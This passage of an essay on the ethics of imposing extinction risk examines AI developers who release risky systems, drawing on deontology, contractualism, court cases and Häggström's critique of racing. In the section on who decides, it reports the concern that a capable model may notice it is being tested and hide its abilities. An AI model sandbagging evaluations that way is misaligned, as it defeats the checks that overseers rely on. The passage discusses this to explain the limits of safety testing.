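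According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lee-Stronach softened this rule in 2018 by letting people neglect very small probabilities. Barrington (2022) likewise notes in *Deontological decision theory* that absolutist theories can give enough guidance if we ignore sufficiently small chances of violating a duty. This approach sensibly permits a trip to the airport. But it brings back a threshold, and the tiny risks a person ignores each day may add up to a large one over a lifetime.

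Lee-Stronach's second rule caps how much an act's benefits can count against a wrong. In the encyclopedia's illustration, saving any number of lives is worth at most 100 points, while killing an innocent person counts as minus 1,000. An act that is certain to kill an innocent person is then never allowed, but a large enough benefit can justify up to a 10% risk of killing one.

A cap handles repeated risks better than Tarsney's proposal does, provided that a single cap applies to all the benefits combined. The total risk then keeps growing, while the total benefit can't count for more than the cap. Suppose for the moment that extinction counts as a loss of the same 1,000 points. Five AI releases, each with an independent 2% chance of causing extinction, carry a total risk of 9.6%, which great benefits could justify. A sixth release raises the total to 11.4%, which is too high for any benefit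 to justify.

If each of the eight billion deaths in an extinction counts for 1,000 points against an act, the largest justifiable risk falls to about one in 80 billion. The cap also applies to saving people, so a company that launched first to stop a more dangerous rival could get at most 100 points for protecting all of humanity.

Lee-Stronach himself asks why helping one person should count for less because others benefit too. He answers that the value of doing good depends partly on not doing wrong to achieve it. If a society owes its happiness to the torture of a child, that happiness does little to justify the torture. This answer is persuasive when some people gain from what others suffer, but much less so when the people at risk are the ones the company is trying to protect.

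### Riskier killing as a worse wrong

In *Risky Killing* (2017), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that the more likely an act was to kill, the more gravely it wrongs the person it kills. In his example, a demolition worker, Allie, blows up a building for commercial reasons and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside. In one version, she had checked the building and there was only a 1% chance that it was occupied. In another, she had heard a voice, which might have been a television, and the chance was 80%. Lazar thinks Allie does Bruce a graver wrong in the second version, while many people would say that she is more to blame but has done the same thing to him.

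One of his reasons is respect. If Allie goes ahead with the demolition at an 80% chance of killing Bruce, she treats avoiding an innocent death as worth no more than 1.25 times the profit, whereas at 1% she might still value it at up to 100 times the profit. His other reason is security, which he understands as safety from wrongful harm that doesn't depend on luck. Someone willing to go ahead at 80% leaves Bruce's life much more to luck than someone who would do so only at 1%.

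This account extends easily to a risk that everyone shares. A developer who launches a system for profit, with a 5% chance of killing everyone, values humanity's survival at no more than twenty times that profit. If she launches it to stop a more dangerous rival, the benefit is a better chance of survival, so the same 5% risk need not show contempt. Dividing a risk among many people does not make imposing it any better. Lazar imagines that ten people were equally likely to be the one in Allie's building, so that each faced an 8% risk. He thinks she wrongs the one she kills as much as if that person had faced the full 80%.

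His account is a problem for an absolutist because it makes the wrong grow with the risk, so there is no point at which a ban begins. Huemer's own solution is similar, and he acknowledges that it gives up absolutism. He would give killing a very large but finite weight and multiply it by the probability, so a 5% chance of killing would count a twentieth as much as a certain killing.

The other drawback of Lazar's view is that it uses the probability the person sincerely and sanely believes, because only that reveals her attitude to the victim. If Allie makes an honest but terrible mistake and puts the risk at 1% when the evidence supports 80%, on this view she shows no more disrespect than if she had been right. The rule is therefore lenient towards companies that assess the dangers of their own products and honestly underestimate them.

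### The Faust parameter

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, wrote *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023. In it he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in return for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

Some readers took this for his estimate of the danger. In a follow-up, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson said it was not, but then gave a similar figure. He put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at around 2%, and the chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity at about the same or higher. His estimate of the risk was therefore about equal to the highest risk he would accept, though he had set that limit for a gain in knowledge,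 not for a better chance of survival.

Häggström reads the parameter more broadly, as a limit on the extinction risk from AI development as a whole, and warns against applying it to each new model. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6, GPT-7 and every new version of competing models. After a few dozen releases, he says, our species would more likely be extinct than alive.

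The arithmetic is simple. If each release carries an independent 2% chance of extinction, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98 multiplied by itself *n* times, and the total risk is 1 − 0.98ⁿ:

| Number of releases | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18.3% |
| 34 | 49.7% |
| 35 | 50.7% |
| 100 | 86.7% |

The total risk passes 50% at the 35th release. For the total to stay at 2% over 35 releases, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

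But releases are probably not independent. If the danger depends mostly on one unknown fact, such as whether a common training method produces systems that turn against people, then surviving the first release is good evidence that the next similar one is safe. In the extreme case, 35 releases would carry no more risk than one. However, newer models are more capable, so the safety of the last one may be little evidence that the next is safe. OpenAI has released GPT-5 and GPT-6 models since Häggström wrote, and humanity has survived them, but that is weak evidence about a system powerful enough to defeat humanity.

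Häggström's warning is correct even if the exact figures are not. Aaronson's definition describes a single bargain, in which humanity takes one risk and receives all the answers. In practice, any answers come gradually, as companies release one model after another, so a limit on the whole bargain has to cover every release.

Such a limit also has to cover all companies together. If five companies each allowed themselves a total risk of 2%, humanity would face a risk of nearly 10%. If they shared a single allowance, each would have a reason to use it up before the others did. The limit therefore makes most sense if someone other than the companies sets it and divides it among them.

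Häggström says only that his own Faust parameter is far below the current risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they deploy a system. To illustrate how much the purpose matters, he imagines a taxi driver who offers to save a family five minutes by jumping a rising bridge, with a 1% chance of killing them. They would refuse, though some of them might accept a 1% risk of death from an operation they badly needed.

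### Lines that courts and physicists have drawn

Courts have also declined to use a fixed probability in cases of reckless killing. In *People v. Hall* (2000), the Supreme Court of Colorado considered the case of Nathan Hall, a lift operator at the Vail ski resort who had skied very fast down a slope and hit and killed another skier, Allen Cobb. Prosecutors charged him with reckless manslaughter. A judge dismissed the charge before trial, reasoning that skiing too fast was not more likely than not to kill someone.

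The Supreme Court reinstated the charge. It held that a risk can be substantial even if the chance of harm is well below 50%, and that the seriousness of the possible harm matters as well as its likelihood. For example, someone who points a revolver with one loaded chamber at another person's head and pulls the trigger takes a substantial risk of killing them, although the chance is only one in six. A jury later convicted Hall of the lesser crime of criminally negligent homicide, and he received 90 days in jail.

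This sliding scale resembles Huemer's solution more than an absolute ban. Because the scale takes account of how bad the harm would be, a court could easily find that a 2% chance of killing everyone is substantial. The developer could still argue that she had a good reason for taking that risk.

The most famous threshold for extinction risk comes from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Some of its physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In a 1959 magazine article, the novelist Pearl Buck reported a conversation with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. By her account, he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower.

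The figure is doubtful. Buck published it fourteen years after the Trinity test, the first atomic explosion, and no known wartime document records such a limit. Hans Bethe, who had led the project's theoretical physicists, later rejected the story and said the calculations had shown that ignition was impossible. In his 1956 memoir, Compton described a stricter rule, that nobody should build the bombs without a firm conclusion that they could not ignite the air or the sea. The memoir suggests Huemer's first option, a ban on any risk at all, while Buck's article suggests his third.

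A 1946 report by the physicists Konopinski, Marvin and Teller found ignition very unlikely but, as Häggström points out, ended by calling further work "highly desirable". The report is dated after the test, so it cannot itself have been the basis for going ahead. Häggström compares it to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which concluded that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, and also called for more research. If Compton did set a limit of three in a million, Aaronson's 2% is more than 6,000 times as high.

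Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that started up in 2008, asked judges to rule directly on a risk of this kind. They feared it might create a black hole or a strange form of matter that would destroy the Earth. Two of them, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho, sued in Hawaii, but the trial judge held that the American government's part in the project was too small for the court to have jurisdiction. An appeal court upheld the dismissal in 2010 because a speculative fear of future harm did not entitle them to sue. The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency order in 2008. Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a complaint in 2010, and held that the complainant had to give a coherent account of the danger, however great the feared harm.

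None of these courts said how large a risk of destroying the world would be too large. They decided who could sue and what a person must show before judges will consider the danger. Someone suing an AI company would face some of the same obstacles, but might have better evidence of the risk, because the company's own leaders may have published an estimate of it.

AI developers also cannot make the kind of scientific case that physicists made for the collider. Physicists pointed out that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and other bodies for billions of years, in collisions at least as energetic as the collider's, and the Earth has survived. For an earlier American collider, one group used such evidence to put the risk below about one in 50 million. Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, objected in 2004 that even this risk would be far too high, because it could mean 120 deaths on average.

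Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in 2010 that a very small risk estimate is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Suppose a safety argument puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is. The real risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the original estimate. This makes it very hard to show that a new technology meets a threshold as low as Compton's. AI developers are not yet close to facing this difficulty, because no natural process has tested systems like theirs and some of their own risk estimates are above 10%.

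## Does it matter that the risk is spread over everyone?

The physicist Adrian Kent converted a one-in-50-million chance of destroying the Earth into an expected 120 deaths. Many people resist that conversion because they think exposing everyone to a tiny risk is quite different from killing 120 people, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. AI developers might hope to benefit from this distinction, because the danger they create falls on everyone alike, including themselves.

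### Three ways to cause 8,200 deaths

Suppose that a company in a world of 8.2 billion people could do any of three things:

- Kill 8,200 people whose names it knows.
- Release a chemical that gives every person a one-in-a-million chance of dying, independently of what happens to anyone else.
- Switch on a machine that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody together and is otherwise harmless.

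Each would cause 8,200 deaths on average, but they differ in almost every other way. The last row of the table shows the same machine with a 5% chance of killing everyone, which is closer to the risk some AI developers attribute to their own work.

| Act | Each person's risk | Average deaths | Chance that nobody dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing known people | Certain death for 8,200, none for the rest | 8,200 | None |
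| Chemical | 1 in a million | 8,200 | Practically none |
| Machine | 1 in a million | 8,200 | 99.9999% |
| Machine at 5% | 1 in 20 | 410 million | 95% |

The chemical will almost certainly kill between 7,900 and 8,500 people. Philosophers call them statistical victims because nobody can identify them beforehand. The machine creates a correlated risk, one that affects either everyone exposed or no one, so it will almost certainly have no victims. Each person's own chance of dying is the same in both cases.

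At 5%, the machine is 50,000 times as dangerous as it would be at one in a million, and it is no longer sensible to compare it with everyday risks. Someone who took a separate one-in-a-million chance of death every day would need about 140 years to build up a total risk of 5%.

Spreading a fixed amount of harm over more people lowers each person's risk, and people find a widely spread risk reassuring because they imagine this case. This is true of the chemical if the number of deaths stays at 8,200, since doubling the population would halve each person's risk. A correlated risk doesn't shrink in this way. If a machine has a 5% chance of killing everyone in its reach, each person's risk is 5% whether it can reach a village or the whole planet, and a longer reach means that more people could die.

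### What each person could accept beforehand

The main philosophical argument that spreading a risk can make it permissible comes from contractualism. On this theory, which T. M. Scanlon did most to develop, an act is right only if we could justify it to everyone it affects. People may object only on their own behalf, so many small complaints cannot add up to outweigh a grave one. For example, the theory implies that we should save one woman's life rather than spare any number of others a mild headache.

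Contractualism is harder to apply when nobody knows whom an act will harm. Ex ante contractualists judge the act by each person's prospects beforehand, so they discount a possible death by its probability. Ex post contractualists judge it by what it does to people, so they don't discount the complaint of someone who dies, however unlikely the death was.

Johann Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) defends the ex ante view with an example that Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) retells and then criticises. A virus will kill a million children unless doctors vaccinate them. One vaccine is sure to save every child but permanently paralyses one leg in each. Another gives each child an independent 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about a thousand children will die.

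Frick would use the risky vaccine. Suppose Ann is the only patient, and full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The paralysing vaccine gives her 8, while the risky one gives her an average of 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. A doctor who cared only about Ann would choose the risky vaccine, and the same is true for each of the other children. Whatever happens, the doctor can tell every family that the choice was in their own child's interest.

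The doctor could not say this about a vaccine that would leave 999,000 children unharmed but was certain to fail for a thousand children whom the doctor could name. Frick would reject that vaccine, although the number of deaths is about the same. His theory therefore explains why killing 8,200 known people is worse than releasing the chemical. In *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (2014), the philosopher S. D. John finds that the ex ante view matches our intuitions about many public health cases, but thinks it may be unable to provide a complete ethics of risk.

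People regularly accept a small risk of death for a small benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions someone who cycles to the shop to save half an hour, though walking might be slightly safer. If people can reasonably take such risks themselves, it seems reasonable to let others impose similar risks on them, provided that everyone gains from the arrangement. Driving is an everyday example. A ban on it would save the people whom drivers would otherwise kill, but it would also remove ambulances and leave most people worse off by their own standards.

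The amount each person must gain depends on the size of the risk. For someone with forty years left to live, a one-in-a-million chance of death reduces life expectancy by about 21 minutes, and a useful machine could easily be worth that. A 5% chance reduces it by two years, and it is much harder to think of a product that would make up for that loss for everyone on Earth. The company's profits would not, since most people have no share in them.

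The ex ante view supports a company that launches a system with an 8% chance of killing everyone to stop a rival from launching one with a 10% chance. If the company's estimates are right, the launch improves every person's prospects, and the company can say so to each of them. But this argument doesn't depend on the danger being widely spread, since the company would have an equally good case if only ten people were at risk.

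### People nobody can name

The legal scholar Barbara Fried doubts that imposing a risk is deeply different from causing a harm. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (2015), she imagines a flu vaccine that kills one in every million people who receive it. If ten million people are vaccinated, each runs a tiny risk, and about ten will die. She thinks our moral verdict on the programme can't depend on whether we describe it by each person's risk or by the number of deaths.

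Fried makes this point against the philosopher James Lenman, who is lenient towards an individual driver because the risk from one trip is tiny. He would be stricter with a government that sets speed limits, because someone is certain to die under any limit it chooses. But those deaths all come from individual trips. Fried adds that no killing is ever completely certain beforehand, so every decision about harm is a decision about risk.

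If the difference is so slight, one could conclude that imposing risks is much worse than people think. Scanlon originally took a view of this kind, holding that the objection of a person who suffers serious injury should count in full, without a discount for the chance that nobody would suffer it. According to Fried, Elizabeth Ashford has argued that this follows from Scanlon's basic commitment to judging principles by their actual effects on particular people. On that reading, a statistical victim's complaint is as strong as anyone's, because she dies all the same, even if nobody knew beforehand who she would be.

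But the ex post view might forbid almost everything. Any general permission to drive, build or vaccinate will eventually lead to someone's death, and that person could object that other people's convenience was not worth her life. Fried calls this "moral gridlock", a phrase she borrows from John Broome. Scanlon tried to avoid it by allowing risky projects if the people in charge take reasonable precautions, but Fried doubts that this differs much from weighing total costs against total benefits. Ashford (2003) concludes in *The demandingness of Scanlon's contractualism* that the theory would remain exceedingly demanding in any world we could realistically bring about. Scanlon has since changed his position and, Rüger notes, credits Frick's work for the change.

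Fried thinks that only principles that take account of how many people are affected can govern ordinary risky activities. She attributes much of our horror at harming a known person to the emotional force of an immediate and certain death. That may be right about rescues, where people spend fortunes to save a few trapped miners but neglect safety measures that would save more. It is less convincing about murder, because a company that kills 8,200 named people knows exactly whose lives it is ending. Fried also expressly leaves crimes out of her argument.

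Rüger argues against the ex ante view with a harsher example. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and will kill them all unless you choose which of two targets he shoots. One target is a single box of ordinary glass, and the person inside would die. The other is a group of 25 boxes of reinforced glass, whose occupants would survive with permanent disfigurement, leaving their lives worth 9.5 on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 10. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists tell you to save her, because none of the others stands to lose nearly as much.

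Now suppose the glass is opaque, and neither you nor the hostages know who is in which box. If the villain shoots at the ordinary box, each hostage has a 25 in 26 chance of escaping unharmed, for an average of 9.62. If he shoots at the others, each hostage's average is 9.52. On the ex ante view, you should therefore let him kill whoever is in the ordinary box. Rüger cannot see why opaque glass should make this permissible, and it is hard to see why it would, since someone is already in that box and is no better off because you don't know who she is.

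AI developers are in a similar position. When a developer puts the chance of disaster at 5%, the system may already have the flaw that would make it kill everyone, or it may be safe. The 5% reflects the developer's ignorance about which is true. Frick lets doctors skip a very expensive test to find the children a vaccine would fail, as long as the limit on spending is itself justifiable. With eight billion lives at risk, very few tests are too expensive, and a developer who launches early to beat a rival has probably skipped some that were not.

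The ex post view gives no better an account of the machine. Its defenders can argue that the chemical is wrong because someone is statistically certain to die from it. But that test yields only a weak objection to the machine, since almost certainly nobody will die and so nobody will have a complaint. Even if the risk were 5%, everyone would most likely live. If defenders instead give a possible death full weight however improbable it is, they can condemn the machine, but they must also condemn ordinary activities such as driving to the airport.

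English law has the same gap, since a polluter who is virtually certain to kill somebody is closer to murder than a developer who will probably kill nobody. Lisa Heinzerling argues in a 2006 article, cited by Fried, that statistical knowledge of deaths is enough for the mental element of murder. Her argument could make many polluters murderers, but it would not cover the developer, even though the developer's 5% gamble is on average 50,000 times as deadly as the chemical.

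### Rights and risks

Philosophers who start from rights have found risk just as hard to deal with. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick considered a risk threshold that would be lower for graver harms, but saw difficulties with it. He also considered letting people act dangerously if they compensate anyone they hurt. That works fairly well for damage such as broken windows, but no one can compensate the dead, and extinction would leave no relatives to compensate either.

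In *The Realm of Rights* (1990), Judith Jarvis Thomson described a man who switches on his hall light and, by an extraordinary coincidence, causes a flash of electricity next door that burns his neighbour. Thomson thought he had infringed the neighbour's right, though nobody could have foreseen the accident and he was not at fault. So on her view, an act that harms someone can infringe their right however small the risk was. But Thomson doubted that people have a separate right against risk itself, so even a reckless developer may have infringed nobody's rights if her machine happens to work.

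Sergio Tenenbaum offers a way to criticise the lucky gambler. In *Action, Deontology, and Risk* (2017), he argues that moral rules such as "do not kill" apply to intentional acts, and that risk changes what kind of act a person performs. He rejects the usual method of multiplying the wrongness of a killing by its probability. In his example, a lorry driver can save days by crossing farmland where children often play, and he would not see them from his cab. It would be wrong for him to do this to sell his wheat, but he might be obliged to do it if the children are almost certainly elsewhere and he is carrying food to a famine.

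On this approach, one can condemn the wheat seller even if he hits nobody, because the judgement depends on his reason for driving and how likely he is to hit a child. It would be no defence that many children shared the danger. A developer who releases a risky system for market share resembles the wheat seller, except that she endangers everyone in the world.

### One disaster or many accidents?

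The ex ante view cannot distinguish the machine from the chemical, because every person faces the same risk from both. Standard cost-benefit analysis cannot either, because it multiplies the expected number of deaths by a dollar value per life. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, put the US Environmental Protection Agency's figure at about $8 million per life. At that rate, preventing each of the three acts would be worth the same amount, about $66 billion.

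Ralph Keeney, a specialist in decision analysis, showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that wanting to share risks equally conflicts with wanting to avoid catastrophes. Suppose that one of two people is sure to die and the other is safe. It would be fairer to give each of them an independent 50% chance of death instead. The average would still be one death, but there would be a 25% chance that neither dies and a 25% chance that both do, which was impossible before.

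More generally, suppose that two people have independent risks of death *p* and *q*, and that *p* + *q* stays the same. The chance that both die is *pq*, and the chance that nobody dies is 1 − (*p* + *q*) + *pq*. Both are largest when *p* and *q* are equal. Making the risks more equal therefore makes exactly one death less likely, and makes zero deaths and two deaths more likely. So anyone who always prefers more equal risks must also prefer gambling with the number of deaths to accepting a fixed number.

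For the chemical, the conflict is slight. If 8.2 billion people share the risk equally, instead of 8,200 people facing certain death, the toll might be a few hundred higher or lower, and few people would reject equality for that reason. The proof also assumes that the risks are independent. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, say that this assumption limits the proof's relevance to real catastrophes, and they extend it to dependent risks.

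Keeney's result is still a useful warning that a risk can be shared perfectly equally and still be a risk of the worst possible catastrophe. A developer who points out that everyone is equally exposed has therefore said nothing about how bad the outcome could be. But the result does not settle which of the two aims should take priority.

In surveys, people tend to be surprisingly willing to accept catastrophes. Rheinberger and Treich describe one that asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground were worse than the same number in separate accidents. Only 20% thought the single accident was worse, while 67% thought the separate accidents were. For *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982), Hammerton and colleagues asked people to choose between the certain death of one anonymous person in a group of 100 and an independent 1% risk of death for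 each member. Of the 118 people who answered, 100 chose the certain death, which guarantees that no more than one person dies. When Keller and Sarin repeated the study, however, 42 of 53 people preferred the gamble.

We can learn little about extinction from these studies, because most of them concern fewer than 1,000 deaths, a loss that a society can survive, and people's answers change with the wording of the question. Rheinberger and Treich discuss an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that is much closer to the machine. One problem has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, another has an even chance of killing 400, and a third is certain to kill 200. Each would kill 200 people on average, but Sunstein would deal first with the threat to 200 million, about two-thirds of the American population. He thought that losing so many people at once would be much more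 than a million times as bad as losing 200.

The economist Thomas Schelling gave a reason to prefer a shared fate. If a family of four must fly, and one of four aircraft has a hidden defect, they should all take the same plane. Each person has the same chance of surviving either way, but travelling together almost eliminates the risk that some of them will be left to mourn the others. By this reasoning, the machine has one advantage over the chemical, which would leave thousands of families bereaved. But if Schelling's family died, their friends, town and country would remain. Extinction would destroy everything that the survivors of an ordinary disaster still have, including the chance to recover, and that seems to matter much more than the absence of mourners.

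### Is everyone in a fair lottery?

A developer might compare the machine to the lots that castaways drew at sea, since everyone has the same chance of dying. Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli (2008), in *Shared Destinies and the Measurement of Social Risk Equity*, describe a choice that helps test this comparison. A ship with four passengers is sinking, and its lifeboat has room for two. The skipper can draw lots for the seats, or he can let all four board and accept a 50% chance that the lifeboat will sink and all of them will drown. Under both plans, each passenger has an even chance of living, and two die on average.

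Gajdos and colleagues leave open whether to draw lots to avoid the worst disaster or let all the passengers board so that they share one fate. Either choice seems defensible, and a group of friends might well prefer to board together.

But both of the skipper's plans share out a danger that he did not create and that the passengers already face. If he could bring all four safely into port, but proposed a 50% gamble with their lives because there was treasure on the other route, their equal chances would be no defence, just as they would be no defence for a man who fires blindly into a crowd. A fair lottery is an answer to a loser who complains that someone else should have died instead, but the people at risk from the machine object to the danger itself. So the comparison with lots helps a developer only if she can show that the danger already existed and that her machine reduces it.

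People also stand to gain and lose different amounts from the same risk. Keeney noted in *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk*, also published in 1980, that large projects such as power plants often put a small group at risk for the benefit of other people. With AI, everybody bears the risk, while the largest profits go to a few companies and their investors. A 5% chance of death shortens life expectancy by about 18 days for someone with a year to live and by three years for someone with sixty. The person with a year to live also has more reason to want a medical breakthrough soon.

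The developer shares the danger, unlike a factory owner who poisons a district he never visits. This is some evidence that she believes in her project, but it does not permit her to endanger others. Häggström's taxi driver, who wants to jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, is likewise not entitled to risk a passenger's life just because the driver will be in the car too.

The lottery also leaves out future generations, who could lose by it too. When people in a lifeboat draw lots, the survivors may still have descendants, whereas extinction prevents every later generation. Häggström takes a conservative estimate by Bostrom that 10 million billion people could still live on Earth, and calculates that the expected loss from a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then be 10 billion lives. But he has come to regard this argument as an impractical detour, since the danger to people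 now alive is reason enough to act.

Future people are a particular problem for contractualists, because someone who never exists cannot object. Fried points out that even if representatives spoke for future people, the ex ante view would heavily discount their complaints, since any particular one of them is so unlikely to be the person harmed. A theory based on what we can justify to each individual therefore leaves out much of what makes extinction worse than other disasters.

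### Consent and the veto

In medicine, the patient's consent or refusal would settle most of this. Häggström asks whether the same rule could govern projects that affect everyone, such as geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). He takes the main difficulty from Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk. If every person has a veto, large projects become impossible. Even if only one person in a billion objected to a worldwide project, there would be eight objectors, and any one of them could stop it. But without a veto, some people must live with risks they have refused. Hansson would not call that informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

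Under Hansson's own test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, exposing someone to a risk is acceptable, even without her agreement, if it is "part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage". Driving roughly passes this test, because even a woman who never drives relies on lorries and ambulances, and she could get a licence on the same terms as anyone else.

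Switching on the machine does badly on the same test, even if the risk is one in a million. Suppose everyone had an equal right to take a one-in-a-million chance of killing one other person. If all 8.2 billion people used this right once, about 8,200 people would die. Now suppose everyone had an equal right to switch on a machine with an independent one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. By the time 700,000 people had done so, humanity would more likely than not be extinct. People can all allow one another to drive, but they could allow only a very few to risk extinction, and those few would need a better claim to the permission than having acted first.

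Häggström would accept collective consent instead of giving each person a veto. He wants elections in which the risk from AI is a central issue and voters understand it, and he says we currently have neither. This is reasonable, but an election in one country would not be enough. Even if every American voted for the machine, about 96% of the people at risk would have no say. It's also not obvious that a majority is entitled to expose a minority to a 5% chance of death, although the majority would be taking the same risk.

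### Germany's rules for driverless cars

A German commission on automated driving has tried to turn some of these distinctions into rules. The transport ministry set it up, and Udo Di Fabio, a former Constitutional Court judge, chaired it. Its June 2017 report contains twenty rules, and the ninth covers unavoidable accidents. It forbids choosing between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, and it forbids offsetting one victim against another. General programming to reduce the number of injuries may still be justifiable. People who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who are not involved.

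The rule seems to forbid trading lives and then allow it, but the commission's answer depends on when the choice is made. When engineers write the program, nobody knows who will be in which accident, so a program that lowers the risk equally for every road user is in the interest of everyone, including those it later fails to protect. The commission compared this to vaccination. But it refused to conclude that a car may kill one person in an actual emergency to save several others, and it admitted that its members had not agreed on every point.

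The philosopher Frances Kamm draws a similar line with an example that Fried discusses. In Kamm's view, a town may let its ambulances speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian killed, but it may not agree in advance that an ambulance will refuse to brake for a pedestrian in its path, even if braking would kill five patients on board. Fried objects that both policies might be in everyone's interest beforehand, and she sees no good reason to let people withdraw their agreement as soon as one of them turns out to be the pedestrian. Her objection is hard to answer logically, but the German line has a practical merit, because a program that makes every journey safer does not require anyone to decide that a particular person should die.

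An AI developer could claim to meet the part of the rule about lowering everyone's risk if her system replaced a more dangerous one, but not by pointing to profits or to benefits for ill people. The part that protects uninvolved people is harder for her to meet. Under it, for example, a car may not swerve into a pedestrian on the pavement to save its passengers. The developer hopes that nobody will die, so launching her system is not a deliberate sacrifice of that kind. But nearly everyone on Earth is as uninvolved as the pedestrian, including farmers who have never used a computer, and a developer who accepts a danger to them for the sake of her customers has ignored the reason for protecting them.

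Another of the commission's rules allows automated cars to be licensed only if they are expected to do less harm than human drivers. Regulators can apply this rule because they know how often human drivers crash, and they can take a model off the road if it does worse. For AI, the corresponding figure would be the chance of extinction if the developer held back. Nobody has measured that chance, and no regulator could recall an AI after it had caused extinction.

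## Do the judges' reasons hold for a small chance of killing everyone?

Lord Coleridge and the judges in *Howe* were dealing with people who had deliberately killed one or two others. Some of their reasons are much weaker when applied to a developer who takes a 5% chance of killing everyone. Two others, about who judges the emergency and about mercy after conviction, are stronger, though neither directly implies that the defences should be barred.

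### Equal worth

Lord Hailsham argued that an innocent life is worth at least as much as the defendant's own. This was a good answer to Howe, who protected himself by killing someone else. A developer doesn't protect herself this way, because if her system kills everyone, she dies too, along with her family and her investors. Nobody can say that she put her own life above theirs.

That helps her less than it seems, because equal worth also means that her life counts as only one. If the engineer at gunpoint releases a system with a 5% chance of killing all eight billion people, on average she saves slightly less than one life and kills 400 million people. Hailsham was comparing one life with one other, where the losses are at least close to equal.

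The answer changes if the danger she averts also threatens everyone. If a company launches a system with an 8% chance of killing everyone to stop a rival's system with a 10% chance, and its estimates are right, counting all lives equally is a reason to launch. Equal worth therefore supports a test of proportion, which several countries without the bar already use. It is a poor reason for refusing a defence without first comparing the risks.

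### Who decides

Coleridge objected that the man who profited from a killing would judge whether it was necessary. The usual reply is that a jury can check his claim afterwards. But no jury will check a developer's claim if her gamble kills everyone, so the objection is stronger against her than it was against Dudley.

A private company has a large stake in its own verdict, and its evidence is hard to interpret. Companies test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, but Häggström gives three reasons why these tests cannot settle whether a model is safe. No finite set of tests covers every situation that will arise in use. A capable model may notice that it is being tested and hide what it can do. The testers also have to run the model inside the company before they know whether that is safe. An impartial examiner would face the same problems, but a company with a launch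 date has more reason to treat an inconclusive result as reassuring.

William Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, does not rule out racing to build a dangerous technology first, but he wants principles that help people tell whether it is really the best path or a "hubristic self-delusion". He suggests asking which rules would be good for everyone in a similar situation to adopt. This test is useful because it exposes a problem with letting a company race whenever it sincerely thinks it is the most careful. Several companies would probably think so and race at once.

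The doctors in *Re A* dealt with Coleridge's problem by going to court before they operated. An AI developer could likewise put her evidence to a regulator or a judge before launching. The objection is a good argument for requiring her to do so, but it doesn't show that the regulator or judge should always refuse.

### Fortitude

Hailsham expected a person of ordinary courage to die rather than kill an innocent person, and critics replied that the law should not demand heroism. That reply does not help most AI developers, who may lose a fortune and a great deal of influence if they stop building AI but would not be killed for it.

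The computer scientist Stuart Russell told AFP that technology executives are locked in an arms race that could wipe out humanity, and called on governments to put the brakes on (AFP's *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*). "Locked" is a fair description of the companies' incentives, but an individual can still resign. A commenter on *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working* on AI insists that we judge people, not just the competition that drives them. The commenter is right to hold people responsible for their choices, but goes much too far in calling everyone who works on the technology reckless and evil, since that includes people trying to make the systems safer.

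However, stopping is not always safe. If a rival is days from launching a system with a 10% chance of killing everyone, a developer who doesn't launch her own still leaves her children facing that risk. She is then a little like the mother whose son will die if she refuses to shoot a stranger, because other people may die if she holds back. She needs more than courage to decide what to do, because she also has to know whether her own launch would make her children safer.

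### Rewarding the claim that a rival is close

Judges in England and California feared that if duress excused killing, gangs would protect their killers by threatening them. AI companies could excuse one another without making any threats. If a rival's progress excused a company's haste, that haste would also excuse the rival's, and both pleas would look stronger as both companies sped up. A court that acquits a coerced killer can still convict whoever coerced him, but here each company would blame the other, and the court might have to acquit both.

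The industry's history gives some support to this worry. As Häggström tells it, DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI grew out of similar ideals and a distrust of DeepMind, and Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI grew out of distrust of OpenAI. Every founder may have been sincere, but the result was four competing companies instead of one.

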